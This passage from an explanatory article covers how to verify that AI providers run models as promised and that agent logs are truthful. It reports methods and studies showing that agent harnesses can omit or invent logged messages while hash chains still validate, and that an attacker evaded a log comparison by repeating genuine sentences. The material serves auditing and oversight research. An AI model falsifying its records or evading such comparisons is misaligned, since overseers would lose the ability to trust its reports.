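The model's provider can also fail to run it as promised, for example by substituting a cheaper version or sampling tokens incorrectly. *DiFR* (2025) checks for this by comparing the provider's tokens with those a trusted copy of the model predicts using the same seed.

When the provider and checker share the seed, their calculations don't have to agree exactly. Suppose the random number for the next token is 0.40, and any number below 0.75 gives "approved". If a rounding difference moves the boundary to 0.7501, the token is still "approved". An honest provider's tokens will therefore nearly always match the prediction, while a provider with a different model or sampling method will produce more mismatches. In tests, the method needed no more than 300 tokens to distinguish almost perfectly between the correct model and one whose numbers had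 been compressed to 4 bits each. The provider has to use an agreed seed, and the checker needs a trusted copy of the model, which a shop that rents a closed model doesn't have.

In other methods, the provider gives a mathematical proof of its calculations. Proving every step takes a lot of computation, so in *Seal, Then Sample* the provider commits to the intermediate results of every layer before a verifier picks some layers for it to prove. The paper reports a complete run on a 70-billion-parameter model but does not claim that proving a few layers authenticates the whole response.

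This limit matters when a customer complains about a single reply. If a provider tampered with one layer out of 80 and the verifier checked eight at random, the verifier would have a 10 percent chance of catching it. If the provider did this in 50 replies and the verifier checked each one independently, the chance of catching it at least once would be 99.5 percent. Such checks are therefore better at exposing regular cheating than at proving that a provider handled one conversation correctly.

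*VeriLLM* (2025) follows the same order for models that run across several computers. Each computer commits to its results, and a hash of all the commitments then determines which results to check. The paper argues that nobody can predict the choice when they commit. But the last computer to commit could see the others' commitments and try several versions of its own, so a beacon would be safer here too.

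### Who can tell that a record is false

All of this depends on a truthful record, and the shop's own software usually writes it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents. They found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and logs what happens.

Some records have a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain. In Syed and Silaghi's tests, a chain of this kind exposed all 1,470 changes to stored runs, with no false alarms on 120 unchanged ones. It can detect that the entire record was replaced only if someone outside the company keeps a copy of the final hash. It can't detect an entry that was false from the start. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit or invent messages as it wrote its log, and the hash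 chain passed as valid in all 28 runs.

Careful reading doesn't solve the problem either. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked three language models and a panel of people whether each record was genuine.

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Genuine records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
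| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also rejected two out of five genuine records. The researchers had refined the alterations until another model could not spot them even when comparing them with the original, so cruder tampering would be easier to notice.

A second, independent log worked much better. Dai and colleagues placed a program outside the harness that recorded every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They compared the two logs automatically, looking for anything that appeared in only one. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 genuine records. It also showed that one harness, SWE-agent, was losing data without anyone's intervention. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent had rejected some of the model's tool calls and left them out of its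 record.

An attacker who knew the rules evaded the comparison by repeating genuine sentences from the record. The researchers stopped this by changing one line of code. A company that controlled the second log could also falsify it. The model provider's stored copies can be used to check for this, and in this study all 708 matched the second log exactly. The study covered only programming tasks of up to seven minutes, so the detection rates may differ for customer service.

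An independent log of the messages sent to the model would show whether the refund shop's instructions really contained a firmness of 7.1. The commitment is meant to show how many times the shop drew before sending them, which the log would not record.

### What existing rules require

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Under the report's auditability principle, an agent's decisions and actions must remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties" during and after a run. The report advises developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and records of the agent's reasoning, and advises companies that deploy agents to protect those logs from tampering. This guidance has no legal force.

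Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Other articles require companies to keep these logs for at least six months, so the log of a conversation in March might be deleted before someone complains about it in October.

The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An ordinary refund agent probably falls into neither group.

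Neither the auditability principle nor Article 12 mentions random draws or seeds. A company that logged every input would capture a firmness level written in the prompt, but it could satisfy the wording of both without recording the personality distribution, the seed or the number of draws.
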